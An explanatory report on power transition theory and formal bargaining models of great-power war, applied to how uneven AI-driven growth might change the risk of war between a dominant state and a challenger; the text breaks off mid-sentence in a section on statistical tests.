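# Power transition theory and AI-driven growth

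## What power transition theory claims

Power transition theory is an account of why great powers go to war with one another. According to the theory, the danger is greatest when a large, fast-growing state that dislikes the existing international order catches up with the strongest state. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out the theory in his 1958 textbook, *World Politics*, and Organski and Jacek Kugler gave it an early statistical test in *The War Ledger* (1980). The theory attributes most of a state's power to growth at home rather than to alliances or conquest, so a technology that changes growth rates should also change the odds of war. This raises the question of whether war between two great powers becomes more likely if AI lets one grow much faster than the other.

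The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. If two leading states acquired AGI on the same day and used it equally well, their relative power might hardly change. It would change if one state gained more from AGI, or if there were an adoption lag, the time by which one state trails another in developing or using a technology.

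### The hierarchy of states

Organski pictured the international system as a pyramid, whereas most theories of international relations start from anarchy, the absence of any government above states. The dominant state is at the top. It is the most powerful state and benefits most from the existing order. Below it are the great powers, then middle powers, then small ones. In *Regional Challenge*, a survey of the theory from the years of the Iraq war, Kugler and Ronald Tammen argue that the dominant state leads by assembling a coalition of states that prefer the same rules, and so is not a hegemon. They count France and Brazil as middle powers, which can make demands that others have to take seriously but cannot contest the leadership. The theory's main prediction therefore concerns only a handful of states at any one time.

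Organski's encyclopedia entry *Power Transition*, written in the 1960s, describes an international order as having recognised leaders, a recognised distribution of power and wealth, and recognised rules of trade, diplomacy and war. The dominant state built this order and benefits from it. Carsten Rauch's *Beyond Peace and War* (2015) notes that it benefits partly through international organisations in which it and its allies hold more than their share of the votes. Other states benefit less, or believe they do. The dominant state can ignore a small country's complaints, but not those of a rising great power. In the rest of this report, a challenger is a great power that is growing faster than the dominant state and is dissatisfied with the existing order.

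### Why a large latecomer catches up

Organski argued that leadership changes hands because countries industrialised at different times. He divided industrialisation into three stages, though he admitted that the process is continuous. In the stage of potential power, the economy is mostly subsistence farming, the government is inefficient, and even a populous country is weak compared with any industrial state. His example was India, which other countries already treated with some deference because of the power it might have later. In the stage of transitional growth, the country industrialises, productivity rises, the bureaucracy becomes more involved in national life, nationalism is strong, and the population grows rapidly because death rates fall. He placed the Soviet Union near the end of this stage. In the stage of power maturity, which the United States and western Europe had reached,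 growth continues but more slowly.

The leading country loses its position because its growth slows. Power is relative, and in a race where all the runners are moving "one may lose simply by slowing down". Organski wrote that if the whole world had industrialised together and at the same speed, there need not have been a major shift in the distribution of power. Instead, countries industrialised one after another, each growing rapidly as it did so, and those with the most people had the most room to grow. A large latecomer therefore tends to pass a smaller pioneer once it reaches a comparable stage of development, as the United States passed Britain.

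Organski applied the argument to China when China was very poor. *U.S.–China Competition* (2024), which attempts to update the theory, quotes him as expecting a "spectacular" rise and naming China "the most serious threat" to Western supremacy. The forecast was good, and he based it on little more than population and stage of development. He did not forecast a war. Kim and Gates note in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* (2015) that he was cautious on that point, more so than many who now cite the theory.

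Organski generalised the slowdown at maturity from the experience of Western countries. He presumed that the Soviet Union and China would slow down too, but added that only the future could prove it. He limited the theory to the period from about 1750, when industrialisation began, to perhaps 2050, when he guessed that it would be complete. He also allowed for an exception: automation might give mature states "a further burst of power" and so prolong their lead. Eventually, he thought, automation would destroy the nation-state altogether, though he did not say how. An AI-driven acceleration in the United States would be such a burst. An equal acceleration in China would instead keep it growing quickly past the stage at which Organski expected it to slow down. The theory gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

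### What counts as power, and as parity

In its later form the theory computes a state's power as a product:

power = population × productivity × political capacity

Productivity is output per person, so population multiplied by productivity gives total economic output, or gross domestic product (GDP). Political capacity is the government's ability to draw resources from its society and use them for its own purposes. Organski and Kugler built an index of it because they found that a state's potential resources alone did not predict who would win a war. Kugler and Tammen treat population as nearly fixed in the short run, productivity as quicker to change, and political capacity as so volatile that they leave it out of their own forecasts. They expected China's population to keep growing for a generation or more, but by 2021, according to *U.S.–China Competition*, China's fertility rate was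 1.2 children per woman, far below replacement.

The main alternative to this measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which combines total and urban population, military spending and personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. Kugler and Tammen report that the index correlates highly with GDP.

Because population, output per head and political capacity are multiplied together, a populous country can match the dominant state's power while its people are still poor. A challenger with four times the dominant state's population and the same political capacity reaches equality when its output per head is a quarter of the dominant state's. At a fifth, it has 80% of the dominant state's power, and at three tenths it has 120%.

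Those two percentages are the usual bounds of parity, or rough equality of power. *Realism and Power Transition Theory* (Rauch, 2018) sets the range at 20% on either side of the dominant state's power. The lower bound is better documented. In the review symposium *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, traces it to the book *Power Transitions* (Tammen and colleagues, 2000). It is a working convention, and nothing in the theory's logic explains why the danger should begin at 80% and not at 70% or 90%. Steve Chan, whose book on the Thucydides Trap was the subject of the symposium, regards the line between parity and dominance as arbitrary.

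Overtaking is the moment when the challenger's power passes that of the dominant state. Preponderance, the opposite of parity, is a distribution of power in which one state is far ahead of every rival. The parity window is the time a challenger takes to go from 80% to 120% of the dominant state's power. Its length depends on the growth gap, the difference between the two states' annual growth rates in percentage points. A wider growth gap in the challenger's favour shortens the window but does not obviously make it safer.

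AI enters the formula most directly through productivity, but it could affect the other terms too. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, a 2026 preprint, argues that the theory is well suited to studying AI because it already derives power from demographic, economic and political capacity, and AI acts on all three. But AI also complicates Organski's claim that latecomers rise because they have more people. If machines can do much of the work that people do, a state can increase its output without increasing its population, and population becomes a poorer guide to how strong a state can get.

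### Equality as a danger

Proponents of balance-of-power theory, the older and better-known view, hold that states' interests constantly collide and that a state far stronger than the rest will be tempted to use its strength. They conclude that peace requires power to offset power, chiefly through alliances. Organski argued the opposite. Under preponderance, he said, the leading state can get its way without a war, and a weaker rival would be foolish to start one, but when the two are nearly equal, both can hope to win. He thought balance-of-power theory had some validity before 1750, when kings of roughly equal strength changed allies at will, but that economic and military ties had since locked states into blocs they could not easily leave. As evidence, he cited the relative peace under British leadership from 1815 to 1914 and the great wars that broke out when challengers came close to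 matching the leading state's power.

The two theories disagree less often than this suggests. Rauch points out that parity is between single states, whereas balance is between whole alliances, so a system can have either without the other. If a dissatisfied power is present, the expectations are as follows.

| Great powers taken singly | Opposing alliances | Balance-of-power theory expects | Power transition theory expects |
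|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal | Equal | Peace | Conflict |
| One far ahead | Equal | Peace | Peace |
| Roughly equal | Unequal | Conflict | Conflict |
| One far ahead | Unequal | Conflict | Peace |

The theories differ only in the top and bottom rows. Rauch placed the world of 2015 roughly in the bottom row, with the United States ahead of China and American allies ahead of China's friends. An AI lead that widened the American advantage would reassure a power transition theorist and worry a balance-of-power theorist.

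Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) is closer to Organski because it also begins from uneven growth. As Joshua Goldstein summarises the argument, in a passage reposted in the P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies*, power grows at different rates until it no longer matches the arrangement of the system, and war resolves the disequilibrium. Gilpin's states, rather like firms in a market, try to change the system when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. A dominant state in decline can make the same calculation, and Gilpin's readers have inferred that it has a motive to attack while it still can. Levy calls the book theoretically rich and historically well grounded, but observes that it never produced a sustained programme of empirical tests. Organski's theory did, so most of the evidence about parity and war concerns his version.

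Neither man thought that war recurs on a fixed schedule, as some other writers of the period did. Goldstein's *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* describes a "leadership cycle" school, led by George Modelski, which holds that a global war produces a new world leader about once a century. If the danger of war depends on growth rates rather than timing, a sudden change in growth can bring the danger forward, postpone it or remove it.

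### Why parity is not enough

In power transition theory, parity gives a state the opportunity to fight with some prospect of success, and a negative view of the status quo gives it the willingness. Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, describe the theory in these terms and regard the combination as its advantage over theories that consider only one of the two. A dissatisfied state that is far behind waits because it would lose, while a satisfied state that has reached parity has little to gain by overturning an order that serves it.

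The standard example is the United States overtaking Britain. Tammen and colleagues date this to between 1875 and 1880, measured by GDP. No war followed, which they attribute to both countries' support for the order that Britain had established. The United States had institutions of British descent, stayed out of European politics and offered a profitable market for British capital, and the British understood that its growth did not threaten the order. Levy accepts that the case fits the theory, because the Americans wanted a larger share of the existing order's benefits rather than a different order. Chan's history of the relationship includes more conflict, such as the *Trent* affair of 1861, when the two governments quarrelled during the American Civil War, and the Venezuelan boundary crisis of 1895–96. By then, a rising Germany worried Britain more than the United States did.

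Rauch doubts that the United States overtaking Britain was a power transition in the full sense. The United States had passed Britain in measured power but for decades showed no wish to run the world, and he would add that wish, which he calls "will to power", to the theory as a separate variable. On his reading, the nineteenth-century case is an example of a country declining to compete, which differs from a country competing and being content.

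It is easy to call a rising state satisfied after it has failed to go to war. Unless satisfaction can be observed beforehand, the theory can be used to explain every peaceful overtaking by saying that the rising state was satisfied, with the peace as the only evidence. Researchers have tried to measure satisfaction by the similarity of states' alliances and by their borrowing costs, but Levy reports that each indicator has drawn substantial objections. Kugler and Tammen concede that there is little consensus about what makes a state satisfied and say that they cannot forecast it. Their claim is also probabilistic, since they expect conflict in about half of overtakings even in a well-ordered hierarchy. Even a good forecast of growth rates therefore supplies at most one of the two conditions for war.

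### Who starts the war

Writers on power transitions often conflate three claims about how war begins: that the challenger attacks, that the declining state attacks first, and that tension between them leads both into war. Each claim requires different evidence, and AI would affect each path to war differently.

Organski held that the challenger attacks, but the question of when it does so remains open. In 1958 he wrote that it attacks before it has caught up, though he also remarked that a weaker state would be foolish to try. Levy develops this objection, arguing that a challenger that attacks early will probably lose and that its position improves with each year it waits. Organski and Kugler, drawing on more cases, placed the attack after the overtaking instead. Tammen and colleagues give both answers. They first say that overtaking gives the challenger a fair chance of winning, then that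 the latest research found that the probability of war rises before the overtaking and falls after it.

The second claim rests on the idea that if waiting favours the challenger, it harms the dominant state. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Tammen and colleagues thought the dominant state unlikely to do this, because it would be breaking its own rules and might split its alliance. Levy finds this unpersuasive. He argues that allies who like the existing order have more to fear from its replacement than from a breach of its norms, and he suspects that attacking a nuclear-armed state would do the attacker far more material than diplomatic harm. Organski and Kugler denied that nuclear arsenals had changed the structure of power underlying international politics. Levy treats the challenger's attack and the dominant state's preventive war as alternative ways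 the same shift in power can lead to war.

The remaining claim is that war begins without either government planning it. Fear, resentment and perceived slights to their status make both governments more belligerent, and a quarrel they would have settled in calmer years escalates into war. Chan finds this mechanism in Thucydides, and something like it underlies the popular idea of a "Thucydides Trap", which Graham Allison applied to a list of historical cases. This mechanism can also combine with the others. Desperation may lead a declining state's leaders to gamble on a preventive war, and anger may lead a rising state's leaders to attack too soon.

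If the dominant state reaches AGI first and pulls ahead, parity recedes and the war that Organski feared becomes less likely. But the challenger now expects to be weaker later, so the motive for preventive war passes to it. If the challenger reaches AGI first, parity arrives sooner, but a state whose power is growing that fast has every reason to wait, and the dominant state has to decide whether to let itself be overtaken. In either case the faster-growing state would prefer to avoid war for now, and one might expect it to offer terms. Power transition theory does little to explain why the other state would refuse them; in Levy's words, it "lacks a theory of bargaining". Later theorists explained such refusals by the commitment problem, a rising state's inability to bind itself not to use its future strength.

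## Formal models of war under shifting power

War harms the winner as well as the loser, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer a settlement that reflects that outcome without the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treated the question of why wars still happen as the central puzzle and argued that the usual explanations do not solve it. For example, a declining state may have good reasons to prefer a war now to a war later, but that does not explain why the rising state fails to offer it a settlement better than either war. Researchers have since built on Fearon's article with models of when a settlement that both sides prefer to war stops being available.

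### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two parties must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less. But any split that gives each party between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting would.

In the general version, let p be the chance that state A would win a war against state B, and let cA and cB be the two sides' costs of war as shares of whatever is at stake. A would rather fight than accept a share smaller than p − cA, and B would rather fight than let A have more than p + cB. Both sides prefer any division between those limits to war. Fearon calls this gap the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB.

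The width of the bargaining range does not depend on p, so two equal states have as much room for a deal as a strong state and a weak one. In this model, parity is not dangerous in itself, and a state that has grown more powerful gets better terms. Because costs are measured relative to the stakes, they also depend on how much the states want what they would be fighting over. Two states with little to gain from beating each other therefore have high costs even if neither expects much damage, which is one way to express what power transition theorists mean by a satisfied challenger.

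Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach the deal. One is private information. Each side has reason to hide or exaggerate what it knows about its own forces and resolve, so the two may disagree about who would win. If both sides in the example were certain of victory, each would value fighting at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good deal but at least one would later have an incentive to break it.

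He considered a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided, but thought this was rarely the real obstacle to a settlement. Robert Powell later argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisibility is itself a commitment problem. If two states could trust each other to honour the result, they could draw lots for an indivisible prize at the same odds that a war would give them and avoid the losses of fighting.

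Powell also argued that private information does not explain every war. For much of the 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made growing concessions in the hope of satisfying him. By 1939, it had become fairly confident of what he wanted and went to war because it was unwilling to grant it, so having more information made war more likely.

### How an expected shift removes the deal

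In a model of shifting power, the odds of winning a war change over time. State B is weak now but will be strong later, and both governments know this. State A, the declining state, may be either the dominant state or the challenger.

The rising state, B, wants to avoid a war while it is weak, so it would promise the declining state, A, a generous share of the stakes for years to come. But no higher authority can hold B to that promise. Once B is strong, it can demand a share that matches its new strength, and A will give way because it would face worse odds in a war. A foresees this, so it values only the part of the promise that B will still want to keep. If that part is worth less to A than a war at today's odds, A attacks.

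According to Fearon, the declining state A fears "the peace it will have to accept" after B has grown, even if it never expects B to attack. He uses the war over Kuwait as an example. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not then have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. He explains German policy in 1914 partly in the same way. German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, and a Russian promise of restraint there would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

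This argument explains how war can occur even when two governments agree about the balance of power, understand each other's motives, and would both like to avoid the costs of fighting. Other accounts of war require at least one of these conditions to fail. Here, the problem is that B's situation will tempt it to ask for more later, whatever it intends now.

Fearon, who applied the argument to AGI in a 2025 essay, noted in the original article that the rising state might escape the problem by giving away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory once did something similar by allowing their rivals compensating gains. Domestic growth is harder to transfer than territory. If AI drove the growth, the nearest equivalent would be to share the technology in a way that is hard to reverse.

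### A condition for war

A simplified version of the argument, borrowing from Fearon and Powell, yields a condition that a reader can check by hand. Suppose the stakes produce a steady stream of benefits worth 1 today, discounted at a rate of r a year. A's chance of winning a war is p0 now, falls to pT over the next T years and then stays there. The winner takes the whole stream permanently, and war costs cA for A and cB for B.

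If A fights now, it can expect

p0 − cA

If A keeps the peace, its share after year T has an upper limit. B could by then secure 1 − pT − cB by fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves A with at most pT + cB. Before year T, B might be so anxious for peace that it lets A have everything, a share of 1. It cannot offer more than that. The years before T account for 1 − e^(−rT) of the stream's present value and the years after it for e^(−rT), so the best peace that A could hope for is worth

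1 − e^(−rT) + e^(−rT) × (pT + cB)

War follows if the first expression is larger than the second. Rearranging the terms gives

e^(−rT) × (1 − pT − cB) > 1 − p0 + cA

The left side is the present value of the least B will accept once it is strong. The right side is the most B can keep without making A prefer war. When the left side is larger, no division is acceptable to both A and B.

Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3, war costs each side 0.1, and the annual discount rate is 5%. The right side of the condition is then 1 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the left side is 0.6 × e^(−0.05T). The left side is larger if T is less than about eight years. A shift that takes five years therefore leads to war, but this condition alone does not imply war if the shift takes ten years.

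The result depends heavily on the costs of war and the discount rate. War follows if A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in fewer years than the table shows.

| Cost of war to each side | Discount rate 2% | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.20 | never | never | never |

As the bottom row illustrates, the condition cannot hold unless A's chance of winning falls by more than the two sides' combined costs, however fast the shift. Contrary to what people usually expect, a more patient government is readier to fight, because it gives more weight to the future years in which it will be weak and wants to avoid them.

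The condition is sufficient for war but not necessary, because it assumes that B would surrender everything in dispute while power shifts. Few governments would do that for eight years. If B instead let A have 70% of the stakes during the shift, which matches A's present odds, then in the case with costs of 0.1 and a rate of 5%, any shift that took less than about 22 years would lead to war.

The derivation also simplifies in the other direction by allowing A to fight at today's odds as soon as it sees the shift coming. A state that needs two years to prepare will fight at the odds of two years from now, and a very fast shift might be over before it could act. In the model, a shorter shift always strengthens the motive for war, but in practice it also reduces the opportunity, and at some speed the lost opportunity must outweigh the stronger motive.

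### Powell's general result

The same structure appears in domestic politics. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found it in models of coups, secessionist civil wars and the design of government agencies. In the coup model, a poor majority that has just taken power wants to prevent a coup during a recession by promising the rich low taxes. The rich know that the threat of a coup will disappear when the economy recovers, and that taxes will then go up, so they launch the coup while they can. In the civil war model, rebels fight a temporarily weak government because it will soon be strong enough to take back whatever it concedes.

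These cases share a few features. Two parties are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either can use force to lock in a share, but force destroys part of the stream, and the shares that they could lock in change over time. Powell proved that in such a setting a peaceful outcome is impossible if, at some point along every peaceful path, the following inequality holds. With A as the declining state and B as the rising one, it reads

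δ × MB(t+1) − MB(t) > V − [MA(t) + MB(t)]

The right-hand column gives numbers for the case above, with costs of 0.1 and a rate of 5%, assuming that A's chance of winning falls evenly over eight years. Each period is one year.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| V | The whole stream of benefits | 1 |
| MA(t) | What the declining state can secure by fighting now | 0.6 |
| MB(t) | What the rising state can secure by fighting now | 0.2 |
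| MB(t+1) | What the rising state could secure by fighting next period | 0.25 |
| δ | The value today of one unit of benefit next period | 0.95 |

The left side of the inequality is the amount by which the rising state's guaranteed payoff grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could get by fighting. This surplus exists because peace saves the costs of war. Powell concludes that bargaining fails when the shift in one period is larger than the surplus. The inequality never holds if the balance of power is constant.

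Powell simplifies the condition for preventive war between patient states. If war destroys a fraction d of the stakes, war is certain when the rising state's chance of winning jumps by more than d / (1 − d). For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points. In the 2004 article, Powell recalled his earlier suggestion that shifts due to unequal economic growth are too small to cause war in this way, but added that plausible numbers for such simple models are extremely hard to find.

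Even a temporary lead can give states a reason to fight. In several of the cases that Powell examined, the party that resorts to force is strong only briefly and acts during that time to lock in a better share. If an AI lead lasted only until a rival caught up in adopting the technology, the rival would have a reason to fight before the lead appeared, and the leader would have a reason to fight before it disappeared.

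### Slow shifts that continue for a long time

The model in Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) shows that slow but persistent shifts of the kind that unequal growth produces can also cause war, even if no single period brings a large change. The war may start some time after the shift has begun. This result contradicts Powell's view that such gradual change is too small to cause war. If Powell were right, formal theory would offer little support to power transition theory, which is about this kind of change.

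The worked case shows how both men can be right about their own models. In the first year of an eight-year shift, the left side of Powell's inequality is about 0.04 and the right side is 0.2, so the yearly change is far too small to cause a war. But A can foresee that B's power will keep growing. Over all eight years, B's guaranteed payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which has a present value of 0.402. This exceeds the initial 0.2 by 0.202, slightly more than the surplus of 0.2. A cannot offset this through bargaining, because B can hand over at most what each year produces and so cannot compensate A in advance for its later gains.

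So the disagreement is partly about the interval used to measure the shift. Powell's inequality is sufficient for war when applied to neighbouring periods, but war can still occur when the inequality doesn't hold, because small shifts can add up to more than B can compensate for. His phrase "large, rapid shifts" fits a surprise attack or a change of government. For economic growth, the cumulative shift matters more, and its effect depends on whether it arrives before discounting has made it unimportant.

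The same reasoning explains why war may be delayed. Suppose that A's chance of winning falls only from 0.70 to 0.68 in the first five years, then drops to 0.30 in the next five, with the other numbers unchanged. At the start, the condition fails (0.36 on the left against 0.40 on the right) because the large drop is too far away. Five years later, it holds (0.47 against 0.42). Both states would rather delay the war and enjoy the benefits of peace in the meantime, but no agreement can prevent it. Compounding growth tends to produce this pattern, with little visible change for years and then a great deal. A long peace early in a power shift is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the shift will be peaceful.

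The models also differ in how they treat the costs of war, and this determines whether small shifts in power are dangerous. In Fearon's original model, a state bears the cost only once. A patient government gives that cost almost no weight against an endless stream of benefits, so nearly any adverse shift is enough for war. Powell usually assumes that war destroys a fixed share of the stream, so the cost stays large however patient the states are. A nuclear war would be closer to Powell's version.

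The models also make assumptions about what causes power to shift. In a later model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, the concessions themselves change the balance, as when a state becomes slightly stronger by gaining a strip of territory. Fearon proved that the state making the concessions never fights to avoid losing everything gradually, as long as small concessions bring only small changes in strength, because each demand leaves it no worse off than a war would. The danger of war returns when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly changes the balance. Growth, by contrast, continues whether or not the declining state concedes anything.

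### Shifts that states choose

In all of these models except the last, power shifts on its own. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro object in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government decides to make. Their leading example is a nuclear weapons programme. Treating these shifts as choices changes the analysis a good deal, because a government can also decide not to invest.

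Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails if a rival can see the investment perfectly. A state does not start a programme that it knows would provoke an attack. The threat of attack deters only programmes dangerous enough to justify a war, but a smaller investment, which might go ahead, would not shift power very much. The large, rapid shifts that cause war in Powell's analysis therefore never begin.

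When a rival cannot see whether a state is building, the state may hope to finish its programme in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival, knowing this, may attack on ambiguous evidence or none. Neither can settle on a safe policy, because if the rival never attacked, the state would be tempted to build, and if the state never built, the rival would have no reason to attack. Rivals therefore sometimes attack states that have no programme at all. Debs and Monteiro add that this is more likely when preventive war is more effective, because the threat then deters most states from building, so more of the suspects are innocent. They apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

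Doubt about whether a shift will happen can also make war less likely. The derivation above assumed the shift was certain. Suppose instead that A's odds of winning may fall from 0.7 to 0.3 over five years or may stay at 0.7, and that A will not learn which until the end. With the same costs, discount rate and generous offers from B, A fights only if it puts the chance of the shift above about 78%. A government that thought a rival's AI programme had an even chance of transforming the balance of power would wait. The two results are compatible because uncertainty weakens the motive for war in any one case, while secrecy removes the deterrent that would have stopped some of those cases from arising.

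AI-driven growth has features of both kinds of shift. A government can choose to build data centres or forbid them, and rivals can observe the buildings. The gain from a better algorithm is much harder to see. Much of the growth would also come from private firms and households adopting the technology for ordinary reasons, and the state could not promise to forgo that growth without giving up prosperity.

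Powell describes another way that arming can lead to war, even if the odds of winning don't shift. A state must pay to deter its rival every year, indefinitely, so a war that costs more than any single year of deterrence might still cost less than deterring the rival forever. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless cost of deterrence "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States then paid for deterrence for nearly four decades without going to war with the Soviet Union or becoming a dictatorship.

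### How the fighting ends

If a commitment problem causes a war, something about the fighting has to remove it, or the two sides will have no more reason to trust each other at the end than at the beginning. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) argues that earlier models explain this only in the trivial case where one side is eliminated and so can't break an agreement. Yet of the 104 wars between states it counts from 1816 to 1991, 67 (64%) ended short of total military victory. In most wars, then, both sides stopped while they could still have fought on, and somehow reached a deal they couldn't reach before.

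Their own model divides a war into battles. Two sides with stocks of resources dispute a prize. In each round they can agree on how to divide it, and then each decides whether to attack. A battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse. If only one side attacks, it runs no risk of collapse in that battle and, in the symmetric case, doubles its chance of making the other collapse. This advantage of surprise is a sudden shift in power of the kind Powell analysed, because a side that holds back gives its opponent the advantage.

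In such a world, only the fear of a long and destructive war afterwards can deter a surprise attack. But both sides know that they would make peace again at the first opportunity, so a threat to fight to the end is not believable. Each battle destroys resources, which leaves less to gain from a surprise attack, and eventually even a modest threat is enough to deter one.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev work through an example of a war between two rational, correctly informed sides. Each side starts with 30 units, and the prize is worth 12. Each battle destroys 1 unit per side and has an 18% chance of making one side collapse. If neither side collapses, they fight 12 battles and make peace in the thirteenth round. By then they have destroyed 24 units, twice the value of the prize. The remaining 48 units give them 24 each, so both are worse off than if they had given the prize away at the start and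 kept their 30.

This answers the objection for wars that arise from the advantage of surprise. Leventoğlu and Slantchev expect it to apply more widely, since the other commitment problems share the same mechanism, but extending it to unequal growth is not straightforward. Destroying resources on both sides leaves less to fight over without necessarily slowing the faster-growing state. For a settlement to last, the war would have to damage whatever was producing the growth, or leave both sides too poor to think another war worthwhile. If an attack only set back a rival's AI programme by a year or two, the declining state would face the same choice when the programme recovered.

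### From conditions to frequencies

The models show what must be true for rational governments to fight. They rule out some plausible explanations, such as the idea that a declining state's fear of the future can alone explain a war. They also identify which quantities affect the likelihood of war and in which direction. Higher war costs make a preventive war less likely, and a faster shift in power makes it more likely as long as the declining state has time to act. The models are explicit enough about the mechanism that experimenters have tested it on volunteers.

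These models don't give the probability that a particular power shift will end in war. Nobody observes the chance of winning a war that has not happened, let alone one ten years from now. Costs as a share of the stakes are no easier to measure. In the worked case, raising them from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the result from war within eight years to no war, however fast power shifts. Powell similarly notes that a model can satisfy the 2004 theorem's inequality, but whether the mechanism is at work in a real dispute depends on how well the model represents that dispute.

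The models also treat each state as a single actor, but Powell shows that divisions within a state can lead to war. A faction in power might choose war over a settlement that is better for the country if winning would improve its chances of staying in office. The faction out of power would gain from a deal that avoided the war, but it cannot credibly promise to share the benefits once it takes over. Two states with a wide bargaining range could fight for this reason even if the balance of power between them never changed.

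Even with better measurement, there may be a limit to how well war can be predicted. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that any sufficient explanation of why a war began will leave its onset partly random. Governments can adjust their demands to everything they can both see about the balance of power. A power shift that is visible to a researcher is generally visible to them too, so they will already have bargained over it. If they still go to war, the cause is likely to be something that one of them did not know and that the researcher does not know either. Leventoğlu and Slantchev dispute the claim that war requires incomplete information, and their example of a war without it is a fair reply. But the inputs to such a model are no easier to observe, so finding out how often power shifts lead to war still requires counting the shifts and the wars.

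## Statistical tests of parity and war

Since 1980, political scientists have tested the link between parity and war by counting power shifts and wars. Their results depend a good deal on which states they compare, how they measure power and which conflicts they include.

### The founding test

The first test, in Organski and Kugler's *The War Ledger*, covered great-power politics from about 1860 to 1975 and measured power by total output. It concentrated on the few strongest great powers of each period, which they called contenders. These included Britain, Germany and Russia before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union after the Second. They followed each pair of contenders for roughly twenty years. Kim (1992), in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, explains that they thought the distribution of power needed about that long to change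 enough for war. Organski and Kugler counted only major wars, which had great powers on both sides and losses comparable to those of earlier major wars.

| Distribution of power within the pair | Pairs | Pairs that fought a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 4 | 0 |
| Parity without overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

Every pair that fought had gone through an overtaking, but half of the pairs with an overtaking stayed at peace. In this sample, overtaking was therefore necessary but not sufficient for major war. No pair went to war at parity without an overtaking, so the finding is narrower than the popular claim that war is likely between equals.

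The evidence that an overtaking is necessary for war comes from only ten pairs without an overtaking, none of which fought, and that is too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each pair had faced a 25% risk of war, there would still have been a chance of about 6% that none of them fought.

The 20 pairs are also not independent, because a world war sets several pairs of great powers against each other at once. Treating them as independent overstates the evidence. If five wars had fallen on 20 pairs at random, the chance that all five would land among the ten with an overtaking is only 1.6%. If the five pairs came from three separate wars and each war counted once, the chance would be about 11%, and with two wars it would be 24%. The overtakings cluster too, because a state that grows quickly tends to pass several rivals in the same period. Kim, who also splits large wars into pairs, has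 ten pairs for 1800 to 1815. He acknowledges that those states did not decide independently and treats his significance tests as a rough guide.

### Before or after the overtaking

Organski and Kugler concluded from their 1980 test that the challenger attacks after overtaking the dominant power, because by their output figures Germany had already passed Britain when each world war began. The later timing still does not explain why a faster-growing challenger would not wait longer.

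William Thompson, who studied world leadership with George Modelski, repeated the comparison with naval strength instead of output and found the reverse, with the challengers in his data fighting before they reached parity. Kim notes that Thompson examined trends in relative naval strength but did no rigorous statistical analysis.

The two findings are easier to reconcile because changes in naval power lag behind changes in economic power. *Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama, 1992) reports from Thompson's own work that Britain and the United States rose economically before they rose at sea, and that naval decline lagged behind economic decline. A challenger therefore passes the dominant state in output first and in warships later, if at all. A war can come between the two overtakings, as in 1914, when Germany had a larger economy than Britain but a smaller navy.

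Houweling and Siccama also have a more basic doubt about the naval evidence. They suspect that Modelski and Thompson identify "global wars" partly by the fact that naval power became concentrated again during them. If so, a new naval leader can, by definition, emerge only during a global war, so the historical evidence could never include a challenger taking the lead in peacetime.

Alliances may also explain some of the delay. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow note that a declining state tends to look for allies. A rising state may then overtake it in domestic resources years before their two coalitions are equally strong. A war that seems late when judged by national output could therefore have broken out when the coalitions were about equal.

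DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assess power transition theory by the standard of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, under which a research programme should respond to awkward results with changes that lead to new, testable predictions. They judge that power transition research has generally met this standard, but they see "signs of degeneration" in its treatment of when wars start and who starts them.

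The dispute also affects the 80% and 120% bounds of parity. Kim and Morrow argue that a shift both governments can foresee should have the same effect on the rising state's demands whether it takes that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's strength.

### Great powers since 1816

Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, had "very serious objections" to Organski and Kugler's 1980 procedure and repeated the test with different data, compiled by Charles Doran and W. Parsons. They divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods, most of them about twenty years long. The cut-off dates did not depend on when wars broke out, so they could not favour the theory by choosing periods that led up to a war. They included every war with a great power on each side, which gave them more wars than Organski and Kugler. They classed two states as unequal if their shares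 of capability differed by 20% or more.

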